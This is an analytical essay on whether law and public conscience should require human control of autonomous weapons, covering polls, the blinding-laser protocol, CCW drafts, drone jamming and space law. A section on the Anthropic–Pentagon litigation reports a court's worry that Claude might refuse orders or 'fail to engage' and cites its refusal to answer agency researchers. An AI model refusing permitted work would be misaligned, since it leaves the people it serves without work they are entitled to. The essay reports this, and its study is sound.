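Campaigners most often cite polls by Ipsos. The company told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of autonomous weapons. It explained that, unlike current drones, such weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how respondents felt about the use of these weapons in war.

| Ipsos poll | Countries | Opposed | Supported |
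|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% |
| Late 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% |
| Late 2020 | 28 | 62% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were unsure. The apparent rise in opposition may partly reflect a change in the countries polled. India was the clearest exception in the two later polls, with more supporters than opponents. About two-thirds of opponents in those polls said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and more than half said the weapons would be unaccountable. Opponents could give more than one reason.

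These polls are good evidence that most people dislike the idea when they first hear it, but weaker evidence of what the public conscience dictates. The question mentioned moral implications, which may have encouraged respondents to think of moral objections, and Ipsos did not tell people how accurate the weapons would be or what an army would use instead. It also surveyed people online, which in poorer countries tends to leave out much of the rural population. The latest of these polls predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made armed drones far more familiar.

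In two survey experiments on Americans, published in 2016, Michael Horowitz tested how firm such opinions are by varying the circumstances in which the United States might develop or use autonomous weapons. Support for developing them rose significantly when participants read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Participants were also much more willing to use the weapons when the purpose was to protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that claims about public opposition should be modest.

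His result doesn't show that people have no moral objection, since people can think something wrong and still make an exception when they are frightened. Many Americans tell pollsters that torture could be justified to stop a terrorist attack, yet few lawyers would conclude that the ban on torture lacks a basis in public conscience. But that ban rests on treaties and settled custom, so it holds even when polls show support for exceptions. An argument that relies on public conscience to supply the missing rule is much more vulnerable to changes in opinion.

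A more recent survey experiment on Americans, published by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka in 2024, suggests that much of the opposition depends on how well the weapons perform. The researchers examined concerns about accidents, responsibility and dignity. Attitudes depended significantly on whether participants believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. There was only limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition.

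This seems to conflict with the answers of the Ipsos respondents who chose the moral line. Perhaps people readily endorse a moral principle on a list but give it less weight when they compare error rates. If so, an appeal to public conscience might support whichever weapon makes fewer mistakes.

Polls are also a doubtful measure of conscience. Peter Asaro argues that conscience requires reflection and public discussion, which an online questionnaire does not provide. General Assembly votes, such as the large majority for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, reflect more deliberation. But governments vote for diplomatic reasons as well as moral ones, and that resolution did not declare the weapons illegal.

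### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty often cite the ban on blinding lasers as a case in which moral revulsion led to law. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC then held several expert meetings. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

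Human Rights Watch quotes a description of this ban as the first time states prohibited an inhumane weapon before anyone used it. That description leaves out the St Petersburg ban of 1868, which also came before armies had widely used the projectiles it covered. Such bans are nevertheless very rare.

Revulsion mattered because existing humanitarian law did not clearly settle whether blinding lasers were legal. It prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but experts disagreed about whether these lasers did. If an army may kill an enemy soldier, it is not obvious that blinding him is worse. Supporters of a ban answered that blindness is permanent, that medicine could do almost nothing for the victims, and that most people are horrified by the idea of deliberately blinding someone. These objections applied to soldiers as well as civilians, so making the lasers more accurate would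 not have resolved them.

States gave up little by banning blinding lasers, because their militaries doubted the weapons' usefulness. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and fog weaken it, and armies already had rifles. Commanders also had to consider what would happen to their own troops if such weapons spread, and a Chinese company was already offering one for sale in 1995. The United States had resisted new rules for years. Weeks before states adopted the protocol, and after campaigners had publicised American laser programmes, the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The American army also cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in October 1995.

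The protocol's precise wording let armies keep the lasers they valued, such as rangefinders and target designators. It covers a weapon only if permanent blinding is one of the combat functions it was specifically designed for. It defines permanent blindness partly by a score on an eye chart, and excludes blinding that is incidental to the legitimate use of other lasers. The ICRC had wanted states to prohibit deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, but the protocol does not go that far.

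We cannot say exactly how much each factor contributed. Revulsion alone was not enough, since it had existed since at least 1986 without producing a ban. Military doubts alone would not have been enough either, since armies often just stop buying weapons that disappoint them, without seeking a ban. Revulsion probably explains why states wanted a rule, while the weapon's limited value and the narrow text explain why they could agree on one.

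Autonomous weapons are a harder case than blinding lasers, which Human Rights Watch acknowledges are a narrower class. Dozens of armed forces already rely on autonomous air defences, and many want more autonomy because autonomous weapons still work when an enemy jams communications.

The drafting also differs, because the laser protocol depends on what designers meant a weapon to do, while the expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do. That definition therefore covers a ship's gun as well as a drone that hunts people. States can still write narrower prohibitions within it, but it does not by itself single out the weapons that people find most repugnant.

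The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people comes closer to the laser model. It would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Mine Ban Treaty. The ban would rule out the drone in the town but not the ship's gun or a munition that searches for enemy radars. A government could support this wording because it values dignity, because it expects such weapons to kill too many civilians, or for both reasons. Armies that want such drones would still have a strong reason to refuse.

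### Ethics in the Geneva texts

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 mentioned ethics by name only once. States were to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" alongside the human assessment of legal obligations. This wording did not specify whose ethics should count or what an officer should do if she thought a lawful strike was wrong. Stop Killer Robots had complained in *Box I* (2025) that an earlier draft did not fully consider ethical concerns.

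In January 2026 the chair explained his team's latest changes at an online meeting with observers. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that one aim was to separate legal from ethical obligations. This was sensible, because a court can ask whether a commander assessed proportionality but would struggle to decide whether she gave ethics enough regard.

When the final week of talks began, the draft still contained a provision under which a human can assess "legal obligations and ethical considerations". On 1 September Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the delegates, urged states to keep it. The reference to ethics was gone by the time states adopted the report, as Human Rights Watch and Panama both observed. The public record does not show who insisted on the deletion.

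The loss of the reference to ethics does not show that governments rejected ethics in particular. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These are mostly technical requirements, and the ICRC had singled out predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations had objected that several of these terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. The reference to ethics may have been removed for the same reason.

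The paragraph based on the Martens clause probably survived. The chair did not mention it when he reviewed the main changes on 3 September, and Human Rights Watch did not list it among the losses. Even if states removed the paragraph, the clause itself would remain in the preamble to the CCW, to which any new protocol on autonomous weapons would be attached.

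## Whether legal tests let technical capability decide

The expert group's final text no longer mentions ethics, so its case for human control depends mainly on compliance with humanitarian law. A government that wanted nothing further could adopt a compliance test, which permits an autonomous weapon whenever people can use it in line with existing law. The objection to relying on such a test alone goes as follows:

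1. A compliance test asks only whether people can use the weapon and still meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.
2. Whether they can depends partly on how well the weapon performs, for example on how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one.
3. Performance improves.
4. The test will therefore permit more and more uses of autonomous weapons, even if no government ever decides that it should.

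Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, similarly complained in November 2026 that technology was developing faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The American military lawyer Christopher Ford defends a test of this kind in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017). He argues that whether an autonomous weapon is lawful depends on the system and how an army uses it, so such weapons can't be judged as a single category. He thinks existing law can govern most of them. He sees no legal objection to a weapon that takes precautions by itself, as long as the commander is reasonably certain it will do so properly. Ford therefore openly accepts the second premise. Under his test, commanders may leave more to the machine if engineers give them better grounds for certainty.

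### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and the law sets no numerical tolerance for mistakes. Suppose a drone with several missiles searches an area for military lorries and examines every lorry there once. Some civilian lorries look like military ones, and the error rate is the share of these that the drone attacks.

expected wrongful strikes = look-alikes per square kilometre × area × error rate

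| Look-alikes per square km | Error rate | Area searched | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5 square km | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 50 square km | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 5 square km | 0.1 |

In the first row, the army should expect about one wrongful strike in every ten missions. Suppose its lawyers accept that risk, and engineers then cut the error rate to a tenth of what it was. If the army still searched only 5 square kilometres, it would expect one wrongful strike in a hundred missions. But it can now search an area ten times as large without exceeding the risk its lawyers accepted. If it does, each mission is as likely to kill the wrong people as before. The officer who approves the larger area may not feel that she has decided anything, because she is applying the same limit as before.

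The third row shows that surroundings matter as much as accuracy. If the army uses the better drone where there are ten times as many look-alikes, it is back to 5 square kilometres.

The formula counts only mistaken identity. If the drone correctly identifies a military lorry beside a crowded bus station and destroys it, the formula counts no wrongful strike, although the attack very probably breaks the rule of proportionality. A target's military value can also change during a flight. Ford gives the example of an unarmed bridging vehicle, which is worth little on a large battlefield until hundreds of enemy vehicles need it to advance.

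Surrender does not fit the formula either. If the drone targeted people, a soldier who raised his hands would be the same man it had correctly identified a minute earlier, not a look-alike, so matching the target profile more accurately would not protect him.

The error rate and the number of look-alikes can change too. Engineers measure an error rate on particular objects in particular conditions, so it may no longer hold if an enemy starts to disguise its lorries as civilian ones. If refugees arrive and raise the number of look-alikes from 2 to 20 per square kilometre, the better drone's expected wrongful strikes over 50 square kilometres rise from 0.1 to 1. The older drone would have the same expected number over its 5 square kilometres, but a commander is much more likely to notice refugees in the smaller area.

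Time is also missing. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment. Cook puts the endurance of Israel's Harpy munition at up to two and a half hours, whereas the newer Harpy NG can search for nine. The longer endurance is technical progress, but it makes compliance harder because the situation on the ground has more time to change. The third premise therefore needs a qualification. Although better recognition widens what a compliance test permits, longer range and endurance add to what the commander must assess before launch.

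### Whether the law could require the machine

A more ambitious version of the argument is that the law might one day oblige armies to use autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Suppose a commander can attack a depot with either infantry or an autonomous weapon. Both are ready and would destroy the depot, but good evidence shows that the autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians. Choosing it looks like a feasible precaution, and if it is, she must choose it.

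Ford does not draw this conclusion, but he shows how new technology can create new duties. If a cruise missile carries a video feed and its operator can abort the flight, he argues, she has to watch the feed and abort if the balance between civilian harm and military advantage changes significantly, which nobody had to do when missiles had no cameras.

Lawyers have had a similar argument about precision-guided bombs. The prevailing view is that an army that owns them has no general duty to use them, since a commander may reasonably save them for targets that need them more. But in a particular attack, she may have no good reason to use anything else. A duty to use autonomous weapons would probably work the same way. It would apply only to armies that already had the weapons, since the duty to take feasible precautions does not oblige a state to buy or build anything.

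Ford's missile also suggests that better technology can increase the human's work, because supervision became a duty once the camera made it possible. If a machine can select targets while a person watches and is able to call off each attack, the duty to take precautions seems to require both. That duty would justify using the machine alone only if there were no time to supervise or no working link, or if experience showed that supervisors made the results worse.

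### Who decides that a weapon is good enough

The claim that nobody decides is the least convincing part of the capability argument. In the worked example, lawyers chose to tolerate 0.1 wrongful strikes per mission, and an officer chose to enlarge the area. Engineers supplied an error rate, which doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

American policy on road vehicles shows how people decide whether an autonomous system needs human control. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) compare it with American policy on weapons. They distinguish direct control, or how far a system depends on a person (such as whether an operator can override it), from indirect control, or how far people can trust its performance. In 2018 the US Department of Transportation issued a policy document that no longer assumed an automated vehicle needs a human driver.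 Several states disagreed and required safety drivers. Better technology made the change possible, but an agency made the decision publicly, and other authorities could refuse to follow it.

An army that relies on a compliance test can also replace direct control with indirect control as its trust in a weapon grows. But it can do so one weapon and one mission at a time, and it need not publish the legal reviews in which it decides. It would be more accurate to conclude that people do decide, but in small steps and mostly in private, and that each step looks like the application of an old standard.

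Others reply that the duties bind people, who must judge each attack however good the machine is. If the operator must make every targeting decision in real time, as ESIL's post argues, no improvement in accuracy removes that duty. But this argument depends on the law requiring judgement in real time, which Ford denies. He finds no legal difference between controlling a weapon by hand and controlling it through a program, provided the program works with reasonable certainty where the army uses it.

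The ICRC's reading is less strict but still limits what accuracy can achieve. It requires the commander to be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful. A lower error rate helps her with this, but it gives her no information about who lives in the extra 45 square kilometres that the better drone can search. Permitted areas should therefore grow more slowly than accuracy, unless the army also learns more about the ground.

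Marco Sassóli, a Swiss-based jurist whom Ford quotes, rejects relaxing the law to suit the technology. He says that using an autonomous weapon that cannot meet a legal requirement is "simply unlawful". This answers the fear that states will lower the standard to accommodate inadequate weapons, but not the worry that capable weapons will increasingly meet it.

The best reply to the capability argument is that some of the required judgements are evaluative, so nobody can score them as right or wrong. Ford thinks computers are well suited to estimating civilian harm, because they can combine data on a weapon's effects, the strength of nearby buildings and how often civilians are present. Military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on the commander's plans. Sassóli regards this as the most serious legal argument against leaving a weapon fully autonomous for a considerable time,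 since the weapon would need constant updates about operations and plans.

Ford illustrates the problem with three enemy battalions, A, B and C, each with 58 tanks. The commander makes the destruction of battalion A her main aim, so her staff program the weapons to value its tanks more highly than the others. As other weapons destroy tanks in battalion B, the value of each tank in battalion A rises, but the weapon that is hunting battalion A does not know this. Ford suggests four remedies:

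- The weapons could share information or observe losses across the battlefield.
- The army could send each weapon on a short task, such as destroying five tanks and returning.
- People could send updates during the battle.
- An operator could supervise throughout.

These remedies might keep the relative values of the tanks up to date, but they do not establish how many civilian deaths the destruction of a tank can justify. Engineers could test a machine against the answers of experienced lawyers, but lawyers disagree about what is excessive, so a high score would show only that the machine agreed with the lawyers who set the test.

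The proportionality rule limits the capability argument far more in towns than at sea or in the desert because, as Ford points out, the rule does not apply when an attack puts no civilians or civilian objects at risk. Technical improvement should therefore widen the lawful use of autonomous weapons first in the settings where the fewest people object to their use.

A supporter of the compliance test may also accept the conclusion, reasoning that the law is supposed to protect civilians and so should permit a weapon that has become safe enough for them. Someone who still objects needs either a moral reason to require a human decision or a reason to distrust armies' private judgements about what is safe enough.

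### Rules that hold however good the machine is

States can avoid the problem by adopting some rules that do not depend on a weapon's performance. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper proposed two such rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships.

The second rule excludes objects that are military only because of their use, location or purpose. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon whose target profile includes the bus may strike it after the soldiers have gone. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object during the weapon's flight. In the worked example, the rule would bar the drone from attacking a commercial lorry that the enemy had requisitioned, even if the drone recognised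 it perfectly.

The ICRC would make the first rule a separate prohibition on both development and use. It would add the second, which covers only use, to the list of measures on human judgement and control. States disagreed in September about whether that list was binding or only gave examples, so a government could accept the wording of the second rule and still treat it as optional. Earlier drafts, including the December 2025 draft, contained such a restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not. Anews reported that after the November conference the ICRC again called for a ban on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people directly.

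Both rules would permit the Harpy NG to attack military radars, and neither would restrict its nine-hour flight. A commander would still be allowed to launch it for that long only if she could anticipate and limit its effects, which depends partly on the weapon's technical capability. The ICRC's proposals would prohibit autonomous weapons from attacking people, or objects that are only sometimes military, however capable the weapons became. They would subject most other uses to something close to a compliance test.

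If a machine became better than soldiers at sparing civilians in towns, the first rule would still forbid armies from using it against people there, and some civilians might die as a result. States could amend the treaty once they had the evidence, but the CCW works by consensus, so an amendment might take years. An advantage of a fixed rule is that governments have to argue in public and agree before machines may target people, whereas under a compliance test an army's own reviewers can approve the change. Whether this advantage outweighs the possible deaths depends on how soon such a machine is likely to exist and how much one trusts the reviewers.

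### Capability in the 2026 definition

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on what a system can do. The December 2025 draft used "can", and the 2026 text uses "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that these words apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The group had considered proposals to base the definition on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them.

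But this definition determines only which weapons the rules cover, not what the rules allow. Similarly, if a law required a licence for any vehicle capable of more than 50 kilometres an hour, more vehicles would need a licence as engines improved, but nobody would gain permission to drive faster. As technology improves, a definition that refers to capability brings more weapons under the rules, whereas a compliance test that refers to capability permits more uses of those weapons.

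The wording also makes evasion harder. Suppose a manufacturer sells a missile battery that crews nearly always operate by hand but that has an autonomous mode. If the definition depended on primary function, the manufacturer could describe the battery as a manual system and avoid the rules. Under the chair's reading, the rules cover the battery because it has an autonomous mode. Being covered does not make the battery unlawful, and crews could still use it as the rules allow.

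A wide definition achieves little if the rules for the weapons it covers only repeat the compliance test. A battery's capabilities would bring it within the definition, but its crew could still use it freely because it performs well enough to pass the test.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives armies a practical reason to want more autonomy. Both sides jam radio signals heavily, and a small attack drone often loses its link near the end of its flight, when it is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance, which lets the operator pick a target on her screen and has software on the drone track it and steer the final stretch even if the signal fails.

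In this form, terminal guidance leaves the choice of target to a person. It resembles a fire-and-forget missile and probably falls outside the 2026 definition. But a drone that tracks a target needs little change to choose one, because it already has a camera, a computer and software that recognises objects. If the software can look for another vehicle after losing the first, the system can choose within a category of targets, and the chair's reading covers it. The Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may have gone beyond tracking, if investigators are right that software selected the object to strike.

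Jamming also changes what the law requires of a commander. If no one can reach the drone, a last check by the operator is not feasible, so the lawfulness of the attack depends on what the commander could expect of the software at launch. A compliance test would then permit the launch only if the software is accurate. This is perhaps the closest real case to the capability argument, although the result depends as much on the enemy's jamming as on the engineers' work.

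Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. No one can jam the cable, and it lets the operator see the target until impact. It adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it will not suit every mission. But it shows that engineers can work on keeping a human decision as well as on replacing it. A rule that required a human decision would give them more reason to work on keeping it.

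### Anthropic and the term "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the question of who decides whether a machine is capable enough reached the US courts. Anthropic, an AI company, had supplied its language model Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

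According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted the freedom to use Claude even in its most sensitive operations.

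A contract that allows "all lawful uses" of a model makes compliance with the law a term of the contract. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so the department can use the model in an autonomous weapon whenever it judges that existing law permits this.

Anthropic's objection was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and denied that he was second-guessing military expertise. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

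The technical objection would disappear once Claude became reliable enough, so it has the same structure as a compliance test. An objection based on values might remain however much the technology improved. Amodei's public statement in February referred to what "today's technology" can safely do.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government can use to exclude a supplier from defence work. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair procedure, and had no reasonable basis for the designation under the statute in that case. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

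On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the statute for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

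Both sides therefore appealed to reliability, but Anthropic feared that Claude would attack when it should not, while the department feared that it would refuse orders to act. An army has good reason to avoid both failures, though only wrongful attacks are a concern of humanitarian law. The evidence for refusals was limited. The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users, according to Lin's order. Lin also found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its terms on the department or directly see how the department used the model. The appeals court was more concerned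 that the company might train its restrictions into later models.

The litigation was still going on in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

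Anthropic said that its product was not ready, and the department insisted on judging for itself, so the dispute does not fit the fear that engineers will decide how armies use autonomous weapons. The two courts ruled on free speech, fair procedure and procurement law, and neither had to decide whether a model like Claude is accurate enough to select targets. The department can make that judgement about any supplier's model, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other companies had never raised the same concerns.

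## Outer space as a comparison

A contract that permits "all lawful uses" lets the government that owns a machine decide, at least at first, what is lawful. The law of outer space developed in a similar way. States wrote the basic law in the 1960s, prohibiting some activities outright and using open terms for others. Governments that had satellites then supplied much of the meaning of the open terms. Space is also a good place to test the demand for human control, because operators work far from their machines and very few people are in space.

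### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is still the main law on military activity in space. Its provisions, reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, vary widely in precision. Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies such as the Moon, or anywhere else in space. It also reserves celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and specifically forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on them.

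Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which need the state's "authorization and continuing supervision". The treaty does not specify how closely a state must supervise a company, and governments have mostly done so through licensing. In the United States, one agency licenses launches and re-entries and another allocates radio frequencies (Ormsbee, 2025, *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*). Because "supervision" here means a government overseeing a company, not a person watching a machine, the phrase is a poor precedent for human control of a weapon.

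Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps "jurisdiction and control" over any object on its register. A satellite that lost its radio and ran out of fuel twenty years ago is still legally under that state's control, although nobody can move it. If a treaty on autonomous weapons used "control" in this sense, an army could comply simply by owning the weapon.

### Non-military or non-aggressive

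On 10 October 1957, six days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the American representative at the United Nations proposed an inspection system to ensure that states used space only for "exclusively peaceful and scientific purposes", by which he appears to have meant non-military purposes. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. *The “Peaceful Use” of Outer Space?* (Grunert, 2021) describes how the American position then changed. Officials realised that a ban on military uses would rule out reconnaissance satellites, and a 1959 policy ordered a study of which definition of "peaceful uses" would best serve American interests. In December 1962, Senator Albert Gore Sr. told a United Nations committee that peaceful meant "non-aggressive and beneficial". He argued that an activity should be judged by its compliance with the United Nations Charter, not by whether it was military.

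Grunert, a US Air Force lawyer, reports that most states with space programmes have come to accept that "peaceful" means only "non-aggressive". But the UN Charter already prohibits aggression, and Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies the Charter to space, so on this reading the word "peaceful" adds nothing. Persoz (2023) makes this criticism, arguing that the new interpretation, which is based on what states have done in practice, in effect empties the principle of meaning.

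State practice could narrow the meaning of "human control" in the same way. If most military powers act for long enough on Turkey's view that the term adds nothing to existing humanitarian law, it may come to mean only compliance with the duties armies already have.

The phrase "peaceful purposes" restricted states least where it stood alone. For orbit, it appears only in the treaty's preamble, which helps lawyers interpret the treaty but does not itself bind states. For the Moon, the phrase is binding and comes with a list of forbidden activities, so a government would find it hard to claim that a missile test there was peaceful because it was not aggressive. Some cases remain doubtful even with the list. Dale Stephens, an Australian expert on military space law, asks in Thomson Reuters' *The urgent legal challenge for military space law* whether soldiers who live on the Moon thereby create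 a military base. The list has also never been seriously tested, because no army has yet had much reason to go there.

### How spy satellites became acceptable

Reconnaissance satellites are the clearest case in which practice settled an open question. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, nobody doubted that the flight had violated Soviet airspace. No treaty established whether a satellite taking photographs from several times that altitude would also violate it.

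Sputnik had already helped to answer the question of whether satellites needed permission to fly over other countries. It crossed the United States and many other countries without their permission, and few governments protested. Sislin and Caddell (2017) report in *From U-2 to CORONA* that four days after the launch, an American defence official was pleased to note that Sputnik had established the international character of orbital space. One Soviet scholar argued that Sputnik did not fly over other countries, because the countries turned underneath it.

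In August 1960, the American CORONA programme recovered its first photographs of the Soviet Union from orbit. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) reports that the CIA had estimated that February that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961. A month after the first successful flight, the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25.

American officials based their legal case for spy satellites on harmless precedents. *NSC Action 2454*, a 1962 National Security Council policy document, observed that nobody had objected when astronauts took photographs or the Tiros satellites photographed the Earth. It conceded that spy satellites performed better, but argued that this accepted practice helped to show that "photographic satellites of any kind are permissible".

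The Soviet Union objected to reconnaissance satellites for a time. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* records that it proposed a ban in a draft declaration of principles, and that its ambassador was still asking the United Nations in September 1963 to prohibit satellites that collected intelligence. By then the Soviet Union had been flying such satellites for more than a year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told an American diplomat that he had seen the pictures, and in 1964 he offered to swap photographs with President Johnson. A record from the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites, adds that he reportedly accepted in July 1963 that satellites could help with disarmament inspections.

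By 1964, American officials considered satellite reconnaissance acceptable in practice, though not yet in formal law. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification". The Space Review calls this phrase a euphemism mainly for satellites, which neither country discussed in public.

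This history partly supports the fear that technical capability will determine how armies use autonomous weapons. The law came to permit satellite reconnaissance once the two strongest states could do it and wanted to continue. But the outcome also depended on both governments deciding that they gained more from observing the other than they lost from being observed. If only one of them had possessed satellites, the Soviet campaign for a ban would probably have lasted longer.

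Supporters of human control should worry most about the American argument from precedent. A government could use the same reasoning to argue that nobody objects to the automatic gun on a warship, that a radar-seeking munition differs only in performance, and that all autonomous weapons are therefore permissible. States that disagree would need to object while the practice is still new and explain why the warship gun is different.

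### Where space begins

If sovereignty covers the air but not space, the boundary between them seems important. The Outer Space Treaty does not define it, and states have never agreed on one. Sislin and Caddell cite a 1970 review that found proposals ranging from 12 miles up to infinity. Some set the boundary at the greatest height at which wings can generate lift, others at the lowest height at which a satellite can complete an orbit. Many people now use 100 kilometres as a convenient figure.

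Others would define space by function, so that the law depends on what a vehicle is doing rather than its height. If the boundary were set at 100 kilometres, a spaceplane returning from orbit that glided across a neighbouring country at 60 kilometres would be in that country's airspace and would need permission. Under a functional approach, the flight would be a space activity, governed by space law from launch to landing.

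The expert group faced a similar choice when it defined autonomous weapons. Its test of what a system "is capable of" is more like defining space by altitude than by function, because an outsider can in principle check a system's capabilities without asking what its owner intends.

States have managed for so long without a legal boundary between airspace and outer space because hardly anything important happens near where it would be. Airliners fly at about 11 kilometres and satellites mostly above 300, so any plausible line would put airliners in airspace and satellites in outer space. The United States has long argued that no practical problem requires a line. Vagueness does more harm in the case of human control, because the unclear cases include the weapons that armies most want to buy, such as munitions that search for hours and drones that continue after jamming cuts their link.

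### A prohibition that does not depend on performance

Article IV's ban on weapons of mass destruction works differently from its "peaceful purposes" requirement. A nuclear warhead in orbit is illegal no matter how accurate it is, how reliable its locks are or how carefully its owner intends to use it. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would work the same way.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* traces the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit to 1963, when the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid the political trouble that Soviet weapons overhead would cause. Both superpowers then renounced such weapons, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty made the promise binding. They gave up little, because missiles on land and in submarines were easier to aim and maintain. Blinding lasers were similarly dispensable because armies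 had rifles.

The Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction does not define them, and it covers only weapons that a state places in orbit or stations in space. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union tested a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. Partly because the missile did not make a full orbit, the American government did not treat the tests as a breach. The treaty also provides for visits to installations on the Moon but has no system for inspecting satellites. In 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

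No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, so the rule has a good record. But Grunert points out that Article IV mentions only weapons of mass destruction, so states may put conventional weapons in orbit. Lee suggests in *Autonomous Weapons, War Crimes, and Accountability* that Article IV might cover autonomous weapons capable of indiscriminate or widespread harm. That seems unlikely, since states have generally understood "weapons of mass destruction" to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and others with comparable effects. An autonomous weapon with a conventional warhead is therefore lawful in orbit unless some other rule forbids it.

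### Human control in orbit

Near the Earth, distance delays radio signals too little to prevent human control. Travelling at the speed of light, a signal takes a few thousandths of a second to reach a satellite 500 kilometres overhead and return, and about 0.24 seconds for a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up. The round trip to the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, which makes steering a vehicle awkward but still lets a person cancel an attack that is minutes away.

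Gaps in contact are a bigger problem. A satellite at 500 kilometres circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, and a single ground station can communicate with it for at most about 12 minutes per pass. An operator with one station would be out of contact for well over an hour at a time. More stations and relay satellites in higher orbits would reduce these gaps, but an enemy can attack or jam those too.

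Speed is the other limit. Satellites in low orbits travel at about 7.6 kilometres a second, so two on crossing paths can approach each other at 10 kilometres a second or more. The time available to a person is roughly

time to decide = detection distance ÷ closing speed − signal delay

Relaying signals through a satellite in geostationary orbit adds about half a second for the picture to come down and the order to go up. If sensors detect an object 1,000 kilometres away, closing at 10 kilometres a second, the operator has about 99.5 seconds to decide. At 100 kilometres she has 9.5 seconds, and at 10 kilometres only half a second. The delay therefore matters little except at distances where the object's speed already leaves too little time for a decision.

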